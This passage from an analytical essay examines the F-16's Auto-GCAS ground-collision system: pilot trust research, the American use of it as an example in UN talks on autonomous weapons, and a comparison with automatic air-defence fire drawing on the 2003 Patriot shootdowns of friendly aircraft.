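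What would count as misuse is also unclear. Koltai and colleagues worry that pilots will treat a safety system as a combat tool, but they also report that its supporters marketed it to pilots and funders as an improvement in combat as well as safety. A pilot who flies lower to avoid enemy radar, accepting some extra risk, may be using the system much as its supporters promised.

Pilots who flew a little lower because they had the system would still be much safer overall. If it prevents 98 percent of ground collisions, as its developers claim, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many otherwise fatal situations for deaths to return to their old level. If it prevents 78 percent, the lowest rate consistent with 12 saves and no failures, they would have to get into between four and five times as many.

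That calculation applies only when the system is available. A pilot who has grown used to flying lower will probably keep doing so after a navigation fault has shut the software down, or in an older jet that never had it, and nothing will then offset the extra risk. This is a good reason to tell pilots clearly when the system is inactive and to measure any change in their flying before it becomes a habit.

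### Help that disoriented pilots say they want

Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2026) interviewed 13 pilots between September 2019 and April 2020 for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*. Most had mainly military experience, nine had flown fast jets, and their average age was 60. Each had to remember at least one episode of disorientation in flight, so the sample leaves out pilots who never noticed that they were disoriented and those who died.

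The interviewer asked about possible aids for disorientation in general. Seven of the nine pilots who had used an autopilot suggested, without prompting, a mode that would fly the aircraft straight and level when the pilot triggered it. They preferred this to sharing control with a machine because it was simple and predictable, and they felt it left them in full command.

Ten pilots discussed how accurate an automatic aid would have to be, and all said that false alarms would do the most damage. The pilot with the most flying hours called an invalid warning "worse than useless". These pilots had a much wider mix of flying experience than the Auto-GCAS test pilots, which suggests that this concern is not limited to fighter pilots or people who worked on the system.

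However, their preferred aid resembles the F-16's Pilot Activated Recovery System and likewise can't help pilots who don't know that anything is wrong. Dixon and colleagues cite an estimate that 85 percent of accidents involving disorientation happen because the pilot recognised it too late or not at all. The interviewed pilots thought they usually noticed it within 1 to 15 seconds. In the steep dive used earlier to illustrate the nuisance budget, an aircraft would lose more than two and a half kilometres of altitude in 15 seconds.

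Dixon and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help depends on what has gone wrong. They favour a pilot-triggered mode for a pilot who is awake but can't make the right control inputs. For a pilot who is physically unable to fly, for example after a G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC), they favour an automatic transfer of control, and they point to Auto-GCAS, which already prevents the resulting crashes. The two work well together because a pilot who notices the problem at 20,000 feet can use the pilot-triggered mode to level the aircraft long before Auto-GCAS would activate.

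The preference for a button shows that some pilots' sense of being in command depends on who starts the shift of control. They were happy for a machine to fly the aircraft if they had asked it to. This does not mean they rejected automatic takeover, since they were not choosing between the two for an unconscious person about to hit the ground.

### Trust in other machines

Lachance reports that a large survey released in April 2015 asked pilots what they thought of Auto-GCAS and of novel forms of autonomy. This may be the survey that produced the 142 responses, but the published findings from those pilots concern Auto-GCAS. The answers about novel systems would be the most direct evidence of whether trust in a fly-up makes pilots more willing to trust other machines, and the Air Force could still release them if it kept them.

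Joseph Lyons, who worked on most of the Auto-GCAS studies, later studied a related question with drones. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment, in which thirteen experienced fighter pilots sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and supervised four drones at a time. They watched for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Each pilot completed six scenarios, and in four of them one of the drones was unreliable.

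Earlier laboratory work had suggested that one faulty machine lowers people's trust in the others around it, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. Lyons and his co-authors did not find this effect. The pilots reported more mental effort with the faulty drone, but they did not trust the reliable drones significantly less. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no clear difference either. The experiment had only 13 pilots, so it could have missed a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat it.

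This seems to conflict with the rumours about Auto-GCAS, whose reputation suffered from the crash of an aircraft that did not carry it. The difference may be that pilots in the simulator could see which drone was at fault, while pilots who heard the rumours could not check what the crashed aircraft had installed. If so, experienced pilots judge machines separately only when they have good information.

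If pilots judge each machine on its own record, a faulty drone would not reduce their trust in a reliable one flying beside it. But the success of Auto-GCAS might not make them more willing to accept other kinds of automatic takeover. They would want evidence that a new system was reliable before trusting it, however many people Auto-GCAS had saved.

None of the studies described here measures whether pilots would let a machine decide to fire. The drone experiment comes closest because it ended in a strike, but the pilot chose which drone would carry it out, and the researchers measured trust in the drones' reliability. The test pilots who chose level 7 were answering a question about a fly-up. Researchers could test whether their answer depends on the task by asking the same pilots to choose a level on the same scale for several actions, such as pulling up from the ground, dodging a missile,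 shooting down an incoming missile and firing at a crewed aircraft. If most pilots accepted level 7 for the fly-up and a much lower level for firing at people, that would be strong evidence that their trust in automatic takeover depends on the task.

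## How the United States used the system in talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2017, government experts have met formally at the United Nations to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) calls human control a core theme of the talks.

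The American delegation brought Auto-GCAS into these talks on 28 August 2018, in the working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. The paper starts from the idea that machines should help commanders and operators do what they intend. Its main concern is preventing unintended engagements, the Defense Department's term for force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. Accidentally killing civilians or friendly troops is one example. An attack on an authorised target can also be unintended, for example if the two sides agree a ceasefire after the operator gives the order but before the weapon strikes.

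Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the other delegations that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible. It said the right level could differ between weapons, battlefields and even functions of one weapon, and that in some cases less human involvement might be better.

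### Judgment without control

Auto-GCAS appears in the paper's eleventh paragraph, which distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control over a weapon. The United States first gives the example of an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises almost no judgment, because the operator reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the computer recommends.

Something like this may have happened in Gaza. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike.

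The paragraph then makes the opposite point, that automation can leave more room for judgment. An operator freed from basic tasks has more time to understand the wider situation, and so to ask whether a target is still hostile.

In its last step, the United States goes further and argues that functions that take control away from people can sometimes carry out their intentions better and avoid accidents. It offers Auto-GCAS as "a useful case to consider" and describes the takeover and the return of control in one sentence. It leaves out the reasoning, which is easy to reconstruct. Pilots intend to avoid the ground, but a pilot who has blacked out or misjudged a dive is no longer flying in a way that serves that intention. When the software takes the controls, the aircraft does what the pilot intended.

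Rescues such as Ocho's are enough to refute the general claim that taking control from a person always makes a machine less faithful to that person's wishes. They can't show how often other machines can take control without this loss, or whether any weapon can.

Auto-GCAS is a better example of intention than of judgment, though. An unconscious pilot exercises no judgment during a fly-up. The pilot did so earlier, by leaving the system on, as did the engineers when they chose its rules. The American position depends on treating decisions people make in advance as human judgment. That is easy to accept for a fly-up, because a pilot's wish to miss the ground does not change during the flight, but the ceasefire example shows that an intention to attack can change within minutes.

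### What the United States did not claim

In the paper, the United States never proposes that a machine should take the authority to fire from an operator who refuses to shoot or fails to respond. Each of its weapon examples starts with a person who fires the weapon or puts it into operation. Auto-GCAS, which is not a weapon, is the only example in which a machine takes control from someone who is using it. The directive also treats an operator's silence differently in at least one situation, since a weapon that can't finish an attack in the intended time must stop or ask for more human input.

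Someone could still stretch the argument to a case where a ship's captain intends to defend the ship and a gunner freezes. A machine that took over the gun might then be carrying out the captain's intention. The eleventh paragraph does not rule this out, because it sets no limit on which functions may take control away. But the argument would also have to assume that the gunner's failure to fire was a mistake, and he may have held fire because he recognised the approaching aircraft as an airliner.

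A second American paper, seven months later, kept to cases where a person makes the first move. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) builds on the 2018 paper but does not repeat the Auto-GCAS example. It describes three uses of autonomy:

- A missile recognises and steers itself to the target that its operator chose.
- Software assesses a possible target, and the operator weighs that assessment with other information before deciding whether to attack.
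- A commander switches on a weapon that later selects targets he did not know about, such as incoming rockets.

The last of these gives the machine the most freedom. Even then, the commander has to judge beforehand whether the weapon will reliably pick out military targets and whether the danger to civilians would be excessive. The commander also has to take feasible precautions, such as warning civilian air traffic and monitoring the weapon while it is on.

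### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

The 2018 paper's main examples of useful autonomy in weapons are three defences against missiles: the Phalanx gun on ships, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot. The United States argues that they can hit incoming projectiles far faster and more accurately than a human gunner. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes in which the computer identifies threats, picks targets and fires, and their interceptors could kill human pilots.

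A person still has to select such a mode. In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, writes that a human turns on the Phalanx's automatic setting only under intense threat at sea, presumably when enemy aircraft and missiles are the only targets in the air. The operator starts that shift of control, whereas in a fly-up the system itself takes control from the pilot. The United States had one example of a machine that takes control automatically and several of machines that use force after a person has set them to do so, but none of a machine that automatically takes over the decision to use force.

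The Patriot is an awkward example because it has shot down friendly aircraft. The United States raises these accidents itself and concludes that operator error often causes such failures, and that better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent them.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey blames time pressure instead. Sharkey is a professor of robotics who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. During the Iraq war, the Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. He cites this as the kind of error that follows when operators have only a short time to veto an attack. Both explanations may be partly right. But if the short veto time is the main problem, more training will have a limited effect, because operators will still have too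 little time to think.

### The case against "human control"

Many delegations wanted the talks to set a minimum standard of human control. The United States objected that states understood the term differently, and that controls vary so much between weapons that lessons from one may not apply to another. It added that existing treaties on conventional weapons are meant to make attackers distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, not to increase human control as such. It argued that control can help with all of this but should not become an end in itself.

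The United States also argued that autonomy can increase a state's control over force. A Hellfire or Javelin missile, for example, homes in on a target that a person has identified, so it is more likely to hit what that person intended. The United States added that people who decide to use a machine remain accountable even when they lack manual control over it, because the machine is not a moral agent.

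Several of these points are objections only to manual control, which advocates of human control need not demand. Puscas quotes the expert group's report on its 2020 session, which states that effective control may not require direct manual control and can include limits on the weapon and on where it operates. The United States recommends similar limits, such as confining a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex or tuning a sensor to signals that only military equipment emits.

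Auto-GCAS therefore shows that a person can do without continuous manual control, but it does not undermine the broader idea of control. A conscious F-16 pilot can override the system or switch it off, and so has a good deal of control in the broader sense. The complaint about vagueness also applies to the American alternative, because a state that wants to avoid a firm commitment can interpret "appropriate" judgment at least as freely as "human control".

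### The case for human control

Sharkey published his guidelines in April 2018, four months before the American paper, so they are not a reply to it. He starts from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. When people reason automatically, they tend to suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. For example, someone who sees people loading tools onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. Deliberate reasoning can correct such mistakes, but stress and time pressure easily disrupt it.

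He then divides control over weapons into five levels:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting an attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
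| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

He rejects even level 3, at which no attack happens without human approval, citing an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. The United States raised essentially the same worry about an operator who presses a button by reflex.

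Sharkey and the United States therefore agree that human approval can be worthless, and much of what he calls control is judgment. He wants the operator to know the situation around the target, take an active mental part in the attack, have time to deliberate and be able to stop the attack quickly. They disagree about what to do when there isn't time for this. The United States would allow more autonomy if the machine performs better, while Sharkey would not allow the attack to go ahead on those terms.

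Sharkey's objection to level 4 applies most directly to an operator who doesn't respond. At that level the attack happens unless somebody stops it, which he argues undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. A fly-up works in much the same way. A conscious pilot has a few seconds to prevent it and an unconscious one can't, so a weapon built on the same pattern would fall at level 4 or 5. Sharkey's guidelines cover only weapons, so he could consistently welcome the fly-up while rejecting such a weapon.

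The International Committee of the Red Cross set out its own conditions a year after the American paper, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a June 2018 meeting with independent experts. It concludes that a person supervising an autonomous system needs to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a physical control or communication link for doing so. An F-16 pilot who has blacked out still has the stick, but he does not understand the situation or have enough time to intervene.

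The ICRC also used aviation as a precedent, but to support limits on autonomy. It pointed out that industry standards for aircraft autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human intervention or a fail-safe, predictable behaviour, and limits on where and how the machine operates. Auto-GCAS fits this pattern fairly well, with its single recovery manoeuvre and its integrity monitors. Aviation experience may therefore support both automatic action and tight restrictions on it.

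The ICRC worries about the predictability of autonomous weapons as well as their reliability. A system is reliable if it seldom fails, and predictable if its user can tell what it will do in a particular situation. An autonomous weapon could work exactly as designed and still leave its user unsure what it would attack, when and where. The ICRC accepts that limits on the task, area and duration can reduce this uncertainty, but doubts that such weapons could comply with the law in any but the simplest settings.

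Neither Sharkey nor the ICRC mentions Auto-GCAS, and no advocate of human control seems to have published a reply to the example. The example takes up two sentences in a paper of 56 paragraphs, so opponents may have had more important points to answer.

### Later American statements

Amanda Wall, a State Department lawyer, repeated the example in February 2020 at a seminar in Brazil, whose proceedings appear in FUNAG's *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She called Auto-GCAS "a useful case study" and acknowledged that it briefly removes the human operator's control. She then turned to the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, arguing that they carry out a human judgment faster than the human could. She did not explain how the fly-up supports the case for them. Wall also thought the two camps had more in common than they realised, and hoped her audience would find American safeguards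 similar to the ones needed for meaningful human control.

Elizabeth Minor of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for such control, spoke on the same panel. In the chapter based on her talk, she and Richard Moyes argue that a weapon which detects people with sensors and automatically applies force to them treats them as objects. They would ban these weapons even if people could control them effectively. Better accuracy or fewer accidents, the benefits for which the United States cited Auto-GCAS, would not answer this objection.

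Two months after Wall's talk, Ford made the related argument that the judgment people exercise while developing and deploying a weapon may matter more than their control at any given moment. His reason was that a modern combat pilot decides whether to fire using software that has already sorted and interpreted the sensor data, much of which the pilot can't check himself. Ford's argument fits a fly-up well. In September 2020, *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* reaffirmed the views in the 2018 paper.

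According to the Lieber Institute, Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department updated in 2023, was still the basis of American policy in May 2026. In March the American delegation had again refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed. Any one of the opponents can block a decision because the treaty works by consensus.

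## Comparing a ground-collision takeover with a machine decision to fire

The American argument from Auto-GCAS applies to weapons only as far as a decision to fire resembles a fly-up. The closest weapon equivalent of the F-16's software would be a hypothetical air-defence battery whose crew normally orders every launch, but whose software fires without an order if it detects an incoming attack and the crew has not responded. This would be a system-invoked takeover of lethal authority. Existing automatic defences differ because a person selects the automatic mode first.

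### Intention and silence

Auto-GCAS relies on the assumption that pilots don't want to hit the ground, which is almost always true. Hobbs and Li (2023) note in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system acts only after a human pilot would have. A pilot who is still diving at that point has almost certainly misjudged the dive, lost track of the ground or blacked out, and the software does not need to determine which.

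An air-defence crew's intention, by contrast, depends on what each object on its screen is. The crew wants to destroy attackers and spare everyone else, so it must work out which is which. Usually it should hold fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, reports that in the Iraq war of 2003 the Army's Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

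If the imaginary crew does not fire, its members may be unconscious, they may have missed the threat, or they may have judged the aircraft to be friendly. In each case, the software receives no launch order. A designer could add a "hold fire" button for the crew to press when they decide not to shoot. A lack of response would then be better evidence that something was wrong. But a crew still trying to identify the aircraft would not respond either, and the software would treat them as unconscious.

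### Who bears a mistake

The F-16 pilot bears most of the risk of a bad fly-up and gets most of the benefit, though a bad fly-up could also hurt a second crew member or a wingman. The pilot's consent isn't complete, since the air force chooses what to install. Still, the person most exposed to a mistake can usually switch the system off.

The battery's software would protect people on the ground by putting at risk people in the air, who can't switch it off and may not know it is there. Military aircrew have accepted dangerous work, including some risk from their own side's mistakes, but the passengers of an airliner have not. The pilot's own interest in a fly-up therefore doesn't justify imposing a similar risk on strangers.

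### Terrain, identity and deception

Auto-GCAS needs data only on the terrain and the aircraft's own motion, which engineers can measure. The software never has to classify the ground, because hitting any of it is dangerous.

A weapon has to distinguish between objects that may look alike on radar. The United States argued that the machine need not assess whether a target is lawful if people limit where it operates or which signals it detects. This approach works well when a physical property reliably indicates legal status, but much less well for aircraft, since a friendly jet and an enemy one can fly the same path at the same speed. A ceasefire can also make an attack unlawful without changing anything a radar measures.

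An enemy adapts to the system it faces, unlike terrain. An enemy could jam or falsify the satellite signals that Auto-GCAS uses, but if the integrity monitors detect this, the pilot keeps flying without protection. Opponents can also study a weapon's criteria for firing, send decoys, imitate friendly signals or fly close to civilian traffic. The directive on autonomous weapons requires testing that includes "possible adversary actions", but testers can include only the actions they think of.

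The designers of an automated weapon must also decide what it should do when it is unsure. An attacker who can create uncertainty can disable software that holds fire when unsure, or provoke software that fires when unsure into shooting at the wrong aircraft. The F-16's designers could choose inaction much more easily, because a pilot is normally still there to fly and no adversary is changing the terrain to confuse the system.

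### Undoing a mistake and returning control

An unneeded fly-up usually loses the pilot a few seconds and perhaps an attack run. In combat it could do more harm, because the climb may expose a pilot who was using the terrain to hide from enemy radar. But the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre and, in most cases, fly back down.

A launch can be reversed only for a very short time. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot system in the late 1970s, notes that an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. This helps only if the operator realises the mistake before impact, and the time available may be no longer than the time before launch, which was already too short for a human decision.

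The two takeovers would also end differently. After a fly-up, the pilot gets back an aircraft that is upright and climbing, whereas the battery's crew would resume control in the middle of a battle. A second missile might be following the first, which would be a reason to leave the software in control throughout the attack, making a new decision to fire each time. Hawley warns that people who have been monitoring an automatic system are slow to notice an abnormal situation and to resume control. He quotes an Army general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

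### A rule for taking over

All these differences affect how sure a machine should be before it takes over. A standard result in decision theory gives the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and define two costs in the same unit:

- C_false is the harm that a takeover causes when there is no real danger.
- C_miss is the harm that a takeover would have prevented when the danger is real but the machine does nothing.

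Taking over has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. The machine should therefore take over when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold is 50 percent if a miss and a false takeover are equally harmful, and 1 percent if a miss is 99 times as harmful.

For a fly-up, the interruption seems trivial beside the loss of a pilot and an aircraft. If it is one ten-thousandth as bad, the threshold is about 0.01 percent, and the software should pull up even when a crash is very unlikely. Yet the F-16's designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing a crash. The rule can explain their choice if C_false includes the harm from what an annoyed pilot does next. Suppose one false fly-up makes a pilot switch the system off for ten years of flying, at 300 hours a year. If a pilot needs a rescue once in 100,000 hours, those 3,000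 unprotected hours would mean an expected 0.03 missed rescues. The threshold then rises from about 0.01 percent to about 3 percent.

For the battery, C_false depends on what the target might be if it isn't a missile. Suppose a real missile would kill six people. Counting only lives lost, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25 percent, if the alternative is a friendly jet with a crew of two. If the alternative is an airliner carrying 150 people, it is 150 / 156, or 96 percent. The same software would therefore need a much higher threshold under a civilian air route than over a closed battlefield. In practice, C_false is an average over everything that could cause a false alarm, including radar errors when no aircraft is there.

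The calculation treats every death alike. Someone who thinks a state has a stronger duty not to kill the innocent than to protect its own soldiers would give C_false more weight and raise the threshold. The laws of war also impose limits that apply even when firing would lower the expected number of deaths.

The threshold also depends on how likely the crew is to act in time. If there is an even chance that they would fire in time on their own, the machine's takeover prevents three expected deaths instead of six, and the threshold for the two-person jet rises from 25 to 40 percent. The threshold is lowest when nobody in the crew can respond.

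### Warnings and takeovers in cars

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) analyse takeovers by cars in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*. Sheridan co-wrote the ten-level automation scale. He and Inagaki argue that "machine-initiated trading of authority", their term for what amounts to a system-invoked takeover, may be indispensable for safety even in systems that otherwise keep people in charge.

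In their first case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver has not braked. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. For a driver who really is failing to respond to a danger, the probability of avoiding the accident is

- with a warning, *P*(computer detects the danger) × *P*(computer detects that the driver is not braking) × *P*(driver responds);
- with automatic braking, *P*(computer detects the danger) × *P*(computer detects that the driver is not braking).

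The first expression has an extra factor that can't exceed 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as warnings do. If the computer detects 98 percent of dangers and never misreads the brake pedal, and 80 percent of drivers respond in time, warnings prevent 78 percent of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 98 percent.

Under the same assumptions, false warnings and false braking are equally likely. But Inagaki and Sheridan note that false braking does more harm, because another car may hit the vehicle from behind. They calculate only probabilities and don't quantify the harm of each error, so their analysis is consistent with the threshold rule but doesn't derive it. A false warning does less harm than a false takeover, so a machine should warn at a lower probability of danger than it needs to take over.

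One suggestion for reducing false alarms is to let the computer decide as late as possible, as Auto-GCAS does. This suits an automatic action better than a warning. Waiting could also help an air-defence battery identify a target, but every second of delay may remove a chance to fire again if the first interceptor misses.

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, a driver begins to change lanes as a faster vehicle approaches from behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel or block the steering. In earlier driving-simulator experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept blocked steering, although blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but are reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer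 never made an error, so these results don't show how many false interventions drivers would tolerate.

The model records only whether a person acts, so it doesn't distinguish a driver who failed to notice the danger from one who deliberately didn't brake. This matters little on a road, where hardly anyone refuses to brake for a real emergency. A battery that fires when its crew hasn't seems to match the braking case, because a necessary action is missing, but the crew may be holding fire on purpose. Firing would then override what the crew wants, as blocked steering does to a driver, so drivers' approval of automatic braking is poor evidence that a crew would accept automatic firing.

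### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about half the time when it activates, because real dangers are rare. Suppose one moment in 100,000 contains a real danger, and the detector catches 98 percent of these dangers but gives a false alarm in one of every 100,000 safe moments. In ten million moments, there would be 100 real dangers, and it would detect 98 of them. It would also give about 100 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its activations would be false.

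These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published the rates for Auto-GCAS. Better detection would barely reduce the share of activations that are false, which would still be half even if the system caught every real danger. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would lower that share to about 9 percent.

The share also depends on how common the danger is, which the designer may not control. The table keeps the same detector and changes only the setting:

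| Real dangers per million moments | Correct activations | False activations | Share of activations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

In the middle row, an activation has about a 49 percent chance of being justified. Under the threshold rule, taking over is worthwhile if a false takeover is even slightly less harmful than a miss. An unnecessary fly-up is much less harmful than a crash, so the system easily meets that condition, at least until pilots start switching it off. Ninety-eight pilots would survive, and about 100 others would lose a few seconds.

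With the same detector, the battery would stop 98 attacks and fire about 100 times at something that was not an attack. Some of those missiles would hit nothing. Others could hit a friendly jet or an airliner, and the number of deaths would depend on who was flying nearby. The detector is as accurate on the battery as on the F-16, but its false alarms are much more dangerous on the battery.

### The case for automatic defensive fire

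The best candidate for a weapon modelled on Auto-GCAS is a defence against an incoming missile when the crew can't respond. Suppose a missile travelling at 900 metres a second appears 18 kilometres from a ship, so it will arrive in 20 seconds. The blast from an earlier hit has knocked out the gun crew, and everyone aboard will be safer if the gun fires.

Several of the objections don't apply to this case. The crew would almost certainly want to fire, they are silent because they are injured, and a warning can't help. The target carries nobody, so a correct shot kills no one except perhaps through falling debris. A missile can also be easier to recognise than an enemy, since few crewed aircraft could match its speed and path. If the airspace is closed to civilians and friendly aircraft are elsewhere, C_false is low and C_miss may be the loss of the whole ship's company. The rule then favours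 firing even at quite a low probability.

Hawley is sceptical of automation but accepts part of this argument. He thinks that defending against many ballistic missiles at once clearly requires a high level of automation, because people who insisted on approving each engagement could be overwhelmed. Operators who trust such a system too little can therefore also cause deaths.

A miss can kill several people even when the attacker uses a single drone. Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) and Arab News' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) cover the Army's investigation of a strike on Port Shuaiba on 1 March 2026. The strike shows how high C_miss can be, but it isn't by itself an argument for a machine takeover. Automatic fire helps only if the defences have detected the target and have a weapon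 that can reach it, but the human response is too slow for them to fire in time.

### The Patriot's record in 2003

The Patriot's use in war tested this kind of argument in both directions. Hawley describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a radar would detect few friendly aircraft. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in much more crowded airspace.

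The system engaged nine real missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the engagements as successes and the other as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of the 1991 war, did not break up in flight, so the system might have done worse against a more difficult attack.

But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that these two shootdowns were 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American units. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is only roughly one in 20,000, but they made up a large share of the engagements because there were only nine real missiles. To keep that share down to 1 percent, the batteries could have made only about one mistake for every 450,000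 sorties.

The rate per observation was lower still. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the Defense Science Board estimates that they had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. It concludes that even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown under those conditions, so the false-alarm problem in the worked example also arose in a real war.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that a missile was coming directly at them. The battery sent a coded "friend or foe" signal and received no reply from the Tornado. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men aboard the aircraft.

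The British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The computer's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had.

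Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. Its flight path was about to change, and the Ministry of Defence says the system would then probably have reclassified it. The crew had about a minute to decide, but their training emphasised reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. Auto-GCAS, by contrast, waits for as long as it safely can. Weapon designers may therefore learn more from how the F-16 system delays than from how it takes over, although a crew that believes a missile is coming at them has good reason not to wait.

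On 2 April 2003 another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Because their reports matched, the operators grew more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

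Hawley gives a different account of how the launch began. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to get a second look before the system fired. When a track appeared, the officer in charge at the battalion ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley also says electromagnetic interference had created a false track and there was no missile. The interceptor searched for a target near the false track and found the F/A-18.

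The two accounts may describe the same order, which an investigator could call a launch order because of its effect. But the difference matters for the American argument that automatic functions carry out human intentions better. Each F-16 rescue supports that argument. If Hawley is right, this case would be a counterexample, because automation turned an order to get ready into a lethal attack that the officer did not intend.

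The shootdown also shows why agreement between detectors can mislead. If two detectors each gave a false alarm once in 100,000 moments, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong at the same moment once in ten billion. But if the same interference or classification fault affects both, the second report adds little, and so does a third operator looking at the same wrong track.

### Operator error or automation

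The official findings only partly support the American view that accidents like these often come from operator error and that closer adherence to procedure could prevent them. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded the soldiers who shot down the Tornado had acted within their procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, so closer adherence to those procedures would not have saved the Tornado.

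The F/A-18 case fits better. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley says an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer who did not stop the engagement after launch. He considers that recommendation hindsight, because the officer and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

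Hawley traces both shootdowns to earlier decisions. He argues that designers automated the engagement process without working out what the operators still had to do or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Training relied on routine drills, and an Army board concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, so some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded.

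In 1992, Hawley had warned the Army about its use of the automatic mode, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic, that the Army trained operators to trust the software, and that this approach suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It also blamed identification equipment that had done poorly in many exercises, and weak communication between air-defence systems. Automation and training explain more of the evidence than operator error alone, especially in the Tornado case, where the crew followed the rules and still killed two allies.

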